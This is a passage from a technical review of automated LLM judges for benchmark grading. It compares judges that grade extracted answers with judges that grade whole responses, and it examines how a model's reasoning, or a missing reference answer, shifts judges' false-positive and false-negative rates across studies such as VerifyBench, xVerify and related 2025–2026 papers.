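All percentages are shares of the total responses. Formatting problems account for a little over half of the failures on tumours and lesions, and about three quarters of those on detection. In most of the rest, the model gave no answer because it declined or stopped early. Treating every unparseable response as a formatting problem would therefore misclassify many of them.

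Models again differ widely around the average. On tumours and lesions, Llama-3.2-11B's "success rate" rose from 14.5% to 97.9% after rereading. This rate measures how often a response yields a usable answer, not how often the measurement is right, because the published rates before rereading are exactly 100% minus the share of responses that the pattern rejected. Llama's failures were almost all formatting failures, but the 97.9% doesn't show how well it measures tumours.

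The second reader can add answers but cannot change one that the pattern already found, which protects the published scores but leaves any misread answer uncorrected. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge behind early reading lessons, similarly sends multiple-choice responses to a judge only when they cannot be parsed, and excludes any that the judge cannot resolve. Its results record which method marked each response, so users can separate the responses marked by the judge from the rest.

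Regrading only the responses that could not be parsed could have recovered at most half a point of the 23.8 points that Qwen-3 32B lost on multiple choice in the 36-model study. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sent only unparseable responses to their trained encoder, agreement with the judge on multiple choice rose from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the encoder graded every response.

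### Two changes at once

MedVision changes only the extractor. The other comparisons replace a rule that checks an extracted answer with a language model that reads the whole response, so they change both the grader and its input. In the notation from the first section, a rule-based checker computes V(g(Q, R), A), while the judge computes a different V from Q, R and A. A gap between their scores could come from either change or both.

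Changing the grader alone could have fixed the score for Falcon's boxed 45. The extracted text already contained the correct number, so a competent judge would have passed it without seeing the rest of the response. For Llama-3 70B's answers on AIME, the pattern extracted nothing, so a better judge would not have helped. Recovering those answers required either the whole response or a better extractor. A better extractor might have been enough, since AIME answers are whole numbers that a rule can easily compare.

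By this reasoning, changing only the grader could probably have recovered most of Qwen-3 32B's loss on multiple choice, and changing only the extractor could probably have recovered most of Llama's loss on mathematics. But the split into parsing and matching can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how the same judge would have marked the extracted answers. The judge also received the question, which the rules did not use. Having the question can by itself affect grading. Without it, the trained encoder's agreement with the judge fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on context extraction, although it stayed at 93.9% on mathematics.

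Besides recovering answers that extraction missed, a judge may give a higher score because the rest of the response leads it to pass wrong answers that it would have failed if it had seen only the extract. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that uses the same judge and changes only what it reads.

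## Does a judge with the reference answer do better on the extract or the whole response?

*VerifyBench* (Li et al.) tested the same judges on the extracted answer and on the whole response, using the same questions and reference answers. When given the whole response, four judges trained to read whole responses graded somewhat better, but another trained judge accepted fewer correct responses. The results for general-purpose models are mixed and partly contradictory.

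### How VerifyBench varies the input

VerifyBench, which is separate from VerifierBench, covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Its 3,989 questions come from university courses and academic competitions. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote one response to each question and put its final answer in a box.

Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed the labels. They accepted different units, chemical names and notations if the meaning was the same. They read the whole response, so they had context that a judge with only the extracted answer lacked.

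Li and colleagues tested fifteen judges with up to 32 billion parameters. They also limited each judge's output to either 8 or about 4,000 tokens, which gives four combinations of input and output limit. The 8-token limit leaves room for a verdict but not for reasoning first, so the eight judges that reason before deciding never reached a valid verdict under it. Their results at that limit appear as dashes or zeros, and a zero here reflects the lack of valid verdicts, not wrong ones.

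The published percentages fit only 3,240 responses (999 in mathematics, 995 in chemistry, 997 in physics and 249 in biology), not 3,989. They also imply that 52% of these responses were correct, although the benchmark's description gives 45%. The share of correct responses differs greatly by subject. A judge that accepted every response would be about 88% accurate in physics, and one that rejected every response would be 55% accurate in biology.

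### xVerify, a judge trained on whole responses

Four of the judges come from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*. They define grading with a two-part formula:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

Here q is the question, r the response and a the reference answer. The extractor ε scores how well each candidate answer in the response suits the question and returns the best one. The comparison function ψ puts mathematical expressions into a standard form, compares the meaning of words, and unifies symbols such as "alpha" and "α". An answer with several parts passes only if every part matches.

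The formula describes the task, but xVerify itself is a single language model that reads the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and returns only a verdict. Unlike ε, it has access to the reference while it looks for the answer.

To train xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 benchmarks in English and Chinese, covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics, short answers and classification. The final training set has 43,204 examples. The researchers created some of these by renumbering options, rewriting answers as equivalent expressions, or rewording closing sentences in one of more than 1,000 ways.

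GPT-4o labelled every example twice. People checked all of the test data, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics problems and the examples on which GPT-4o's two labels differed. Chen and colleagues then trained 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on new responses to benchmarks in the training data, and on responses to seven benchmarks that were not in it.

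| Grader | Accuracy, familiar benchmarks | Accuracy, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass rules (multiple choice and mathematics only) | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Math-Verify (mathematics only) | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| CompassJudger 32B | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| xVerify 0.5B | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| xVerify 14B | 97.2% | 96.7% |

Even the smallest xVerify model came within a point of GPT-4o on new benchmarks, but it did worse on the new mathematics problems. Its F1 score on those, which combines precision and recall, was 80.0%, compared with 87.9% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for the 14B version of xVerify.

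All the LLM judges in this test read whole responses, so their lead over the rules doesn't show which input is better. Judges also score higher on this test if they follow the annotators' labelling conventions. When a response revised its answer through calculation, the annotators used the later answer. They marked a response wrong if it never settled on an answer. If a response gave a clear answer and was then cut off during a final check, they used the answer already given.

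xVerify learned these conventions from whole responses. Its training data included some that were only a sentence long, but a bare answer is still an unusual input for it. Part of any improvement with whole responses may therefore come from its training. Li and colleagues used xVerify's prompt for every judge, which could also favour the xVerify models.

### Trained judges with each input

The table gives recall, the share of correct responses that a judge accepted, for the seven judges that could give a verdict within eight tokens. The last column comes from the test with the longer limit.

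| Judge | Extracted answer, 8 tokens | Whole response, 8 tokens | Whole response, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | 82.5% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| xVerify 3B | 80.8% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| xVerify 8B | 82.3% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| xVerify 9B | 84.9% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0% | 93.7% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.6% | 91.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 91.1% | 83.6% | 88.4% |

This table swaps the published recall figures for the 0.5B and 9B versions of xVerify on whole responses with the eight-token limit, to correct an apparent error. The published figures would mean that the 9B version correctly rejected 122 wrong physics responses, which is impossible because there were only 121. The results for the longer limit do not have this problem.

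All four xVerify models accepted more of the correct responses, by 2 to 5 points, when they read the whole response rather than the extract. The 9B version's overall accuracy also rose, from 89.1% to 91.0%. This 1.9-point rise is much larger than the 0.1-point difference between its two runs on whole responses.

Because the numbers of correct and wrong responses are known, the 9B version's marks can be reconstructed approximately:

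| xVerify 9B | Extracted answer | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted, of 1,693 | 1,437 | 1,501 |
| Wrong responses accepted, of 1,547 | 98 | 101 |
| Measured accuracy of QwQ-32B | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| Youden's index, J | 0.79 | 0.82 |

QwQ-32B's true accuracy on these responses was 52.3%. The judge's estimate was still too low when it saw the whole response, but two points closer than when it saw the extract. On net, the judge accepted 64 more correct responses and only about three more wrong ones, so the extra text hardly increased the total number of false positives, though individual verdicts may have changed in both directions.

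Most of the improvement was in mathematics. xVerify 9B rejected 167 of the 362 correct mathematics responses when given only the extracted answer, and 127 when given the whole response. The missing text can therefore account for only about a quarter of the 167 false negatives. The rest probably come from difficulty in comparing the answers, or from differences between the judge's standards and the annotators'.

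A trained judge may not benefit from seeing more text. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a small judge trained by Huang and colleagues, accepted 94.0% of correct responses when given the extracted answer but only 86.4% when given the whole response, a difference of about 130 responses. It could write up to 4,000 tokens in both tests. Long responses may be harder for such a small model to follow, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

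### General-purpose judges with each input

The table compares the accuracy of xVerify 9B and Qwen2.5 14B by subject, with both limited to eight tokens. Two of the figures for the extracted answer, xVerify's in mathematics and Qwen's in chemistry, are calculated from the overall scores and the scores in the other subjects.

| Subject | xVerify 9B, extract | xVerify 9B, whole | Qwen2.5 14B, extract | Qwen2.5 14B, whole |
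|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.0% | 83.0% | 50.6% | 78.4% |
| Chemistry | 96.5% | 96.3% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Biology | 89.2% | 90.0% | 57.8% | 54.6% |
| Physics | 91.8% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Overall | 89.1% | 91.0% | 75.5% | 84.1% |

xVerify's changes in chemistry and biology each amount to about two responses, so they mean little. Qwen's overall accuracy rose by 8.6 points, almost entirely because of mathematics. Its accuracy fell by about three points in biology and physics.

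Qwen's score on extracted mathematics answers is surprisingly low. Rejecting every answer would have scored 64%, because most of the responses were wrong, and a judge that can see the question and the reference answer should do better than that. The low score might come from a problem with the prompt or with how the judge's verdicts were read, in which case the measured gain from grading the whole response would be overstated.

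The recall figures for the Qwen2.5 judges are even harder to interpret. According to Li and colleagues, these models give their verdict without reasoning first. A higher output limit should therefore make almost no difference, because it doesn't affect the first eight tokens. But in mathematics, the 7B model's recall with the whole response was 92.0% under the short limit and 47.5% under the long one, while its accuracy barely changed. At least one of these recall figures is probably wrong, unless the verdicts were read differently in the two runs.

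Because of this discrepancy, it is unclear whether Qwen2.5 14B was more lenient or stricter when it judged whole responses instead of extracted answers. One set of figures implies that it accepted 24% of wrong responses when it read the whole text, and the other implies 10%. QwQ-32B's measured accuracy would be 59% under the first set and 47% under the second, compared with 56% when Qwen2.5 14B saw only the extracted answers.

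Both sets of figures show that Qwen2.5 32B's recall fell when it judged the whole response, from 91.1% to 83.6% in one set and 88.4% in the other. Its accuracy also fell slightly in biology and physics. This judge is an exception to Li and colleagues' conclusion that general models gain substantially from more context and longer outputs.

### Judges that can reason before the verdict

All fifteen judges gave usable verdicts on whole responses when they could write up to 4,000 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy, then recall:

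| Judge | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 0.5B | 79.4 / 54.1 | 94.7 / 94.5 | 87.2 / 91.1 | 92.4 / 92.8 | 88.6 / 84.8 |
| xVerify 3B | 81.2 / 56.9 | 95.0 / 96.2 | 88.8 / 90.2 | 91.9 / 92.2 | 89.4 / 85.4 |
| xVerify 8B | 81.6 / 55.8 | 96.3 / 96.5 | 89.2 / 91.1 | 92.6 / 92.7 | 90.1 / 85.5 |
| xVerify 9B | 82.8 / 64.9 | 96.2 / 96.5 | 90.0 / 92.9 | 94.0 / 94.9 | 90.9 / 88.7 |
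| general-verify | 68.8 / 88.1 | 75.1 / 88.6 | 73.1 / 85.7 | 94.3 / 97.7 | 79.0 / 93.0 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier 1.5B | 76.2 / 81.2 | 80.7 / 86.3 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 88.8 / 89.5 | 81.9 / 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9 / 47.5 | 89.4 / 93.6 | 54.6 / 29.5 | 86.7 / 86.6 | 82.4 / 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.1 / 59.1 | 90.2 / 86.0 | 62.2 / 34.8 | 91.7 / 92.5 | 84.8 / 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.1 / 71.3 | 85.3 / 96.5 | 62.2 / 48.2 | 95.4 / 97.4 | 85.3 / 88.4 |
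| Qwen3 8B | 70.8 / 74.3 | 88.0 / 93.9 | 81.5 / 83.0 | 95.1 / 97.4 | 84.4 / 90.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 85.4 / 80.1 | 92.6 / 95.9 | 84.3 / 92.9 | 97.0 / 98.5 | 91.1 / 93.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 / 70.7 | 83.8 / 93.0 | 83.4 / 92.0 | 95.9 / 97.2 | 84.7 / 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 64.7 / 74.6 | 75.4 / 85.4 | 74.8 / 77.7 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 77.1 / 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 76.2 / 78.7 | 81.1 / 85.1 | 68.7 / 64.3 | 95.7 / 97.3 | 83.0 / 88.7 |
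| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 72.4 / 78.7 | 79.1 / 96.5 | 72.3 / 85.7 | 96.6 / 99.4 | 81.8 / 93.5 |

The overall accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B is published as 81.2%, but its subject scores imply the 85.3% given here.

Qwen3 14B and xVerify 9B had almost the same overall accuracy but made different errors. Qwen3 accepted 94% of correct responses and about 12% of wrong ones, while xVerify accepted 89% and about 7%. Both had a J of about 0.82, so by that measure neither is better for comparing models.

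A trained judge can also be far too lenient. The general-verify model accepted 93% of correct responses but also about 36% of wrong ones. Overall, the trained judges outside the xVerify family were less accurate than most of the general-purpose models. Larger models were not always more accurate either, since Qwen3 14B clearly outperformed Qwen3 32B.

These judges are old by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones should make fewer mistakes with either input. Their results also come from a single generator, QwQ-32B. A model with shorter responses would give the judge less to read, and one that left its final answer unboxed more often would make extraction less reliable.

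### What the extra text can change

The rest of a response can supply information that extraction removes, but it can also contain results that the model did not choose as its answer. This table gives an invented example of each effect, and the extent to which VerifyBench tests it:

| Extra text | Example | Possible effect | Test in VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The box contains 1, and the text says that speeds are in km/min. The reference is 60 km/h. | A judge can accept a correct answer | Part of the overall result, not counted separately |
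| Definition | The box contains 2m + 1, and the text defines m. The reference uses another symbol. | A judge can tell whether the expressions agree | Part of the overall result, not counted separately |
| Option text | The response chooses "B. 212 °C", but option B is 100 °C. | A judge can notice the contradiction | Little or no test, as the questions favour open answers |
| Answer missed by the extractor | The response boxes the answers to parts (a) and (b) separately. The extractor returns only the last box. | A judge can recover the missing part | Weak test, as the prompt asked for a box |
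| Intermediate result | The derivation contains 60 km/h, but the final answer is 90 km/h. | A judge can accept a wrong answer | Part of the overall result, not counted separately |
| Abandoned answer | The response first gives 60 km/h, then changes it to 54 km/h. | A judge can grade the old answer | Part of the overall result, not counted separately |
| Length | The answer follows several thousand tokens of working. | A judge can miss or misread it | Long responses, but no results by length |

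When an answer's option letter and content conflict, its grade can depend on both the judge's input and the grading convention. Chen and colleagues told annotators to follow the content, so they would mark "B. 212 °C" wrong if B was the correct option but listed a different temperature. A judge that received only the letter would mark the same answer right.

A judge may already have access to other information that the whole response restores. For example, if a response gives only an option letter, a judge can find the option's text in the question. This is one reason the whole response might add less for a judge that has the question than for one that doesn't.

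One response to a physics problem in VerifyBench contains several intermediate results. It integrates a particle's acceleration to find its velocity, integrates again to get x = 3t² + 10 and y = 2t², and then eliminates t to get x = 3y/2 + 10. Only the last equation answers the question, which asks for the trajectory. A judge with the whole response has to find that equation among the others. If the reference were written as y = 2(x − 10)/3, a judge with either the extract or the whole response would also have to recognise that the two equations are equivalent.

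The results for xVerify 9B give some indirect evidence about these effects. If it had often graded intermediate or abandoned answers because they matched the reference, it should have accepted more wrong responses when it read the whole text. It accepted about three more out of 1,547. The annotators had marked responses wrong when a correct derivation ended in a wrong answer, so accepting one would have counted as an error. But corrections on other responses could have offset some new false positives, and there is no count of how many wrong responses contained the reference answer.

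The gain in mathematics could come from definitions or parts of the answer that were missing from the extract, or from extraction faults. The comparison cannot distinguish these causes because the judge saw either the boxed answer alone or a full response of thousands of tokens. Researchers could find out which text helped by adding only the closing sentence to the boxed answer, then the definitions, and finally the full reasoning. They could test the harm from abandoned answers by removing those answers from the full response and grading it again.

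### The input in newer grading pipelines

Some newer projects have chosen one input or combined the two without measuring the effect of that choice. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, uses a separate model call to extract the answer "to reduce evaluation noise". The extraction prompt contains the response but neither the question nor the reference answer, so the model can't use the reference to choose between candidate answers. If the response contains several answers, the model returns all of them, separated by commas. This avoids losing part of an answer, but the comparison step has to distinguish parts of one answer from competing answers.

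*OpenResearcher* (2026), a system that generates examples of long research tasks, uses a single judge to extract the answer and grade it, with essentially the same prompt as the original Humanity's Last Exam grader.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) switched from a judge to exact matching of option letters on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, after a human check showed that the judge gave too much credit on these questions. The new rules extracted an option from 98.5% of 345,600 responses and counted the rest as wrong. The switch changed both the grader and its input, so it doesn't show whether the judge would have given less credit if it had seen only the extracted letter.

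*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) keeps each judge fixed and varies whether its input includes the reasoning, but it gives the judge no reference answer.

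## Does seeing the reasoning help a judge that has no reference answer?

A judge without a reference answer must recall the answer or work it out, so the reasoning in a response can help or mislead it. In the main experiment on this question, small judges accepted many more wrong answers when they were given the reasoning. Stronger judges became stricter when a small model had written the reasoning, but accepted most wrong answers when a more capable model had written it.

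### Why the task is harder

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, define judging without a reference as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question. If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can solve it can also grade it, by solving it and comparing answers. Judging should therefore be no harder than solving, and could be much easier, but for language models the two are often about equally hard. When Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and MATH, the share of questions on which a model judged every option correctly was close to the share it could answer without seeing any options.

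One of their examples shows why grading can be harder without a reference answer. The question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B used the right formula and numbers for the gas and got 2.89 J/K. With the reference, a judge only has to see that 2.89 is not 0, but without it, the judge has to notice the word "total" and know that it includes the surroundings, after reading several steps of correct physics that answer a different question.

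Reasoning can also expose a mistake. In an example from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Qwen3-8B names the wrong person as the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Its reasoning also places the song on the album *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. A judge that doesn't know the girl's name may still know the album and so have a reason to doubt the answer, but if it doesn't know the album either, the reasoning will just seem coherent.

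### Ten judges with and without the reasoning

In that paper, Tu, Ni and Bi gave ten judges 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics. In the main test, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and each judge saw the question with either the answer alone or the answer and the reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B labeled the answers right or wrong by comparing them with the reference answers.

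The prompt told the judges to reply with one word, "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, so they could not work through the problem first. A reply of "uncertain" counted as a rejection, even though a judge can be unsure about an answer without thinking it is wrong.

On Natural Questions, showing the judge the reasoning as well as the answer raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the labels from 75.8% to 84.0% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 58.2% to 33.2%. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. With the reasoning, Qwen3-8B passed 88.0% of all the answers, up from 57.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 18.8%, down from 43.0%.

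Tu and colleagues report both kinds of error as shares of all answers, which makes them hard to compare when most answers are wrong. Dividing each by the share of wrong or right answers gives the false positive and false negative rates:

| Judge | False positives, answer alone | False positives, with reasoning | False negatives, answer alone | False negatives, with reasoning | J, answer alone | J, with reasoning |
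|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The paper classes the last three judges in the table as strong and the other seven as weak, though the table shows only three of the weak ones. All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning, and J fell for each.

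Seeing the reasoning made Claude reject more answers, both right and wrong. It accepted 81 fewer of the 384 wrong answers but rejected 40 more of the 116 right ones. Its agreement with the labels rose because most of the answers were wrong. If half had been right and its error rates had stayed the same, its agreement would have fallen from 81% to 74%, so the reasoning made it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

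J rose for only one of the ten judges, DeepSeek-V3.1, and that small rise could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, however, DeepSeek's J fell from 0.47 to 0.25, and its false negative rate rose from 38% to 68%.

### Why weak judges seem to improve at mathematics

On GSM8K, the Qwen3-8B judge's agreement with the labels rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning. But accepting every answer would have given 94.0% agreement, and the judge nearly did that, passing 99.0% of them. It rejected almost no right answers, down from 24% without the reasoning, but it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. Youden's J for the judge fell from 0.36 to 0.13.

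The effect of the mix of right and wrong answers is clearer on MATH-500, where Tu and colleagues also tested a subset with 70 of each. On the full set, where 84.8% of answers were right, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose slightly when it saw the reasoning, from 85.0% to 86.6%. On the balanced subset it fell from 67.9% to 57.9%, as the number of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 37 to 59. GPT-4o's agreement on the same subset was much higher but also fell, from 95.7% to 90.0%. Only Llama-3.1 8B improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%, mostly because it rejected fewer right answers.

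Claude had the opposite problem on GSM8K, rejecting 34% of the right answers when given the answers alone and 30% when also given the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can easily solve these problems if it writes out the steps, so it probably rejected right answers because it wasn't allowed to write them out and was required to be certain. A judge that can write out its own reasoning should have less need for the tested model's reasoning on such problems.

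### Reasoning from a stronger model

The strong judges' caution disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning. On Natural Questions, 46.4% of its answers were right:

| Judge | False positives, answer alone | False positives, with reasoning | Pass rate, answer alone | Pass rate, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% | 46.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% | 52.8% | 91.6% |
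| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% | 46.0% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% | 48.8% | 69.8% |

When the four judges saw only the answers, the measured accuracy was within about 6.5 points of the true accuracy for every judge. When they also saw the reasoning, it was 23 to 49 points too high. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they did not test this, for example by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the same argument.

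Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a related pattern when 15 models judged each other's full responses without a reference. Judges caught errors less often when a stronger model had written the response. The study didn't test judges on the answer alone, so it can't show whether the answers or the reasoning made those errors harder to catch. In the table above, the difference clearly comes from the reasoning, since the judges caught most of the wrong answers without it.

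These effects could badly distort a comparison between models, and neither input gave a usable one here. Qwen3-8B's true accuracy was 23.2% and DeepSeek's was 46.4%, a gap of 23.2 points. When Claude judged the answers alone, the measured gap was 5.8 points. When it also read the reasoning, the gap was 51.0 points, because Claude was too strict with one model and too lenient with the other.

### What in the reasoning changes the verdict?

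To find out which features of the reasoning matter, Tu and colleagues added four sentences of general knowledge to it. The sentences were true but had nothing to do with the question, such as the length of the Earth's orbit around the Sun. In another version, one of the four was false. The table shows pass rates on a different sample of Natural Questions, where 44.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right:

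| Judge | Answer alone | Original reasoning | Four true sentences at the start | Four true sentences at the end | One false sentence, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The irrelevant sentences had a much larger effect than the false one. The paper describes the use of irrelevant sentences as a loss of fluency, although each sentence is fluent and merely unrelated to the question. Making more of the sentences false did not lower the pass rate steadily.

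An ideal judge would ignore irrelevant text. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1% of the answers when the irrelevant sentences came first, so it must have rejected nearly all of the right ones. GPT-4o must have rejected more than half of them. A strong judge can therefore be very sensitive to the form of the reasoning, even when its verdicts look more selective than a weak judge's. Part of the drop may come from the prompt, since a strange opening could reasonably make a judge less certain.

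Using a separate judge makes little difference if that judge sees the reasoning. On another sample, Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them. As a separate judge, it passed 61.7% with the reasoning and 53.7% without it.

### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges are also susceptible. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models on questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The judges saw the image but no reference answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 180 answers, 96 of them wrong, and the reasoning that went with them. The judges then rated each answer with and without that reasoning:

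| Judge | False positives, answer alone | False positives, with reasoning | False negatives, answer alone | False negatives, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 72.9% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 65.6% | 22.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 56.2% | 81.2% | 27.4% | 8.3% |
| Mean of all 14 | 57.6% | 71.4% | 23.3% | 11.7% |

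On average, the judges accepted more answers of both kinds. Cai and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its willingness to accept. If z converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve, the two measures are:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

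A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. When the judge saw the reasoning, c fell by 0.45 on average, while d′ showed no clear change. The judge's overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% depending on the type of explanation. But the average error rates in the table imply that the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini rose from 67% to 79%, although only 47% of its answers were right.

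The effect of an explanation depended on its content. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for generic filler that made no argument for the answer. Reasoning copied from a different question made all 14 judges more likely to reject the answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient on the main set. The explanations hardly changed Gemini's verdicts, while Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, Luna did become more lenient on a second dataset. All these error rates are high partly because the test is hard, and each percentage point is only about one answer.

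*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a task built on puzzles in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong solution, it adopted the solver's rule and followed the solver's worked examples but did not check the rule against the grid that mattered. The pairs of models in this test included Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5.

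### What a reference answer adds

If the judge's main weakness is that it doesn't know the answer, a reference should help more than the reasoning does. Chandak and colleagues compared judging with and without a reference on Qwen2.5-7B's responses to hard MATH problems, using Math-Verify as the standard. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with Math-Verify, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. Qwen3 1.7B, a model hundreds of times smaller, reached 0.97 with a reference.

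People then graded about 800 responses from each of two datasets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a selection of the best-checked questions in GPQA. The tested models saw the questions without the options, and the human graders used the correct option as the reference. Some questions make little sense without their options, so the final comparison used only the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that were specific enough and had a single correct answer. On both sets, recent models judging with a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did much worse, and for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors were false positives.

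Persuasive reasoning can't fully explain those false positives. When the tested model reasoned before answering, Chandak and colleagues graded only the final answer it put between tags. A judge that doesn't know the answer can evidently accept a plausible wrong one without seeing an argument for it.

The grader's task also differs between the two prompts. With a reference, the grader must only check for a match, not assess correctness, while without one it must judge whether the response is correct "to the best of your knowledge". The prompt without a reference still includes the rule that a number must be within 1% of the ground truth, although this judge doesn't have the ground truth.

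### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge depends on its own knowledge. Experts in business and finance wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each response. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

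Five of the models then served as judges. Because they had also answered the questions themselves, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had not. The judges saw whole responses and could reason before deciding. They graded with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human grades:

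| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
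| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges were barely better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. A human reference raised kappa on those questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. The fifth judge, Yi 1.5 34B, was weak without a reference both on questions it had answered correctly and on those it had answered wrongly, but it also improved greatly with one.

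These responses included any working the tested models had written, but that working did not make up for the missing knowledge. Having the judge solve the problem first did not reliably help either, because a judge that solves it incorrectly then compares responses with its own wrong answer.

Comparisons are cleanest within a row because the judge grades the same responses each time. GPT-4o's kappa with a human reference is higher on the questions it got wrong, but this may only reflect a different mix of right and wrong responses.

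Zhou and colleagues add that the link between solving and judging ability depends on how hard the problems are. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were steadily better judges. On easy problems there was little room for improvement, and on very hard ones verdicts improved only after the judge's ability passed a certain level. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one therefore doesn't always help.

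### When the reference is wrong

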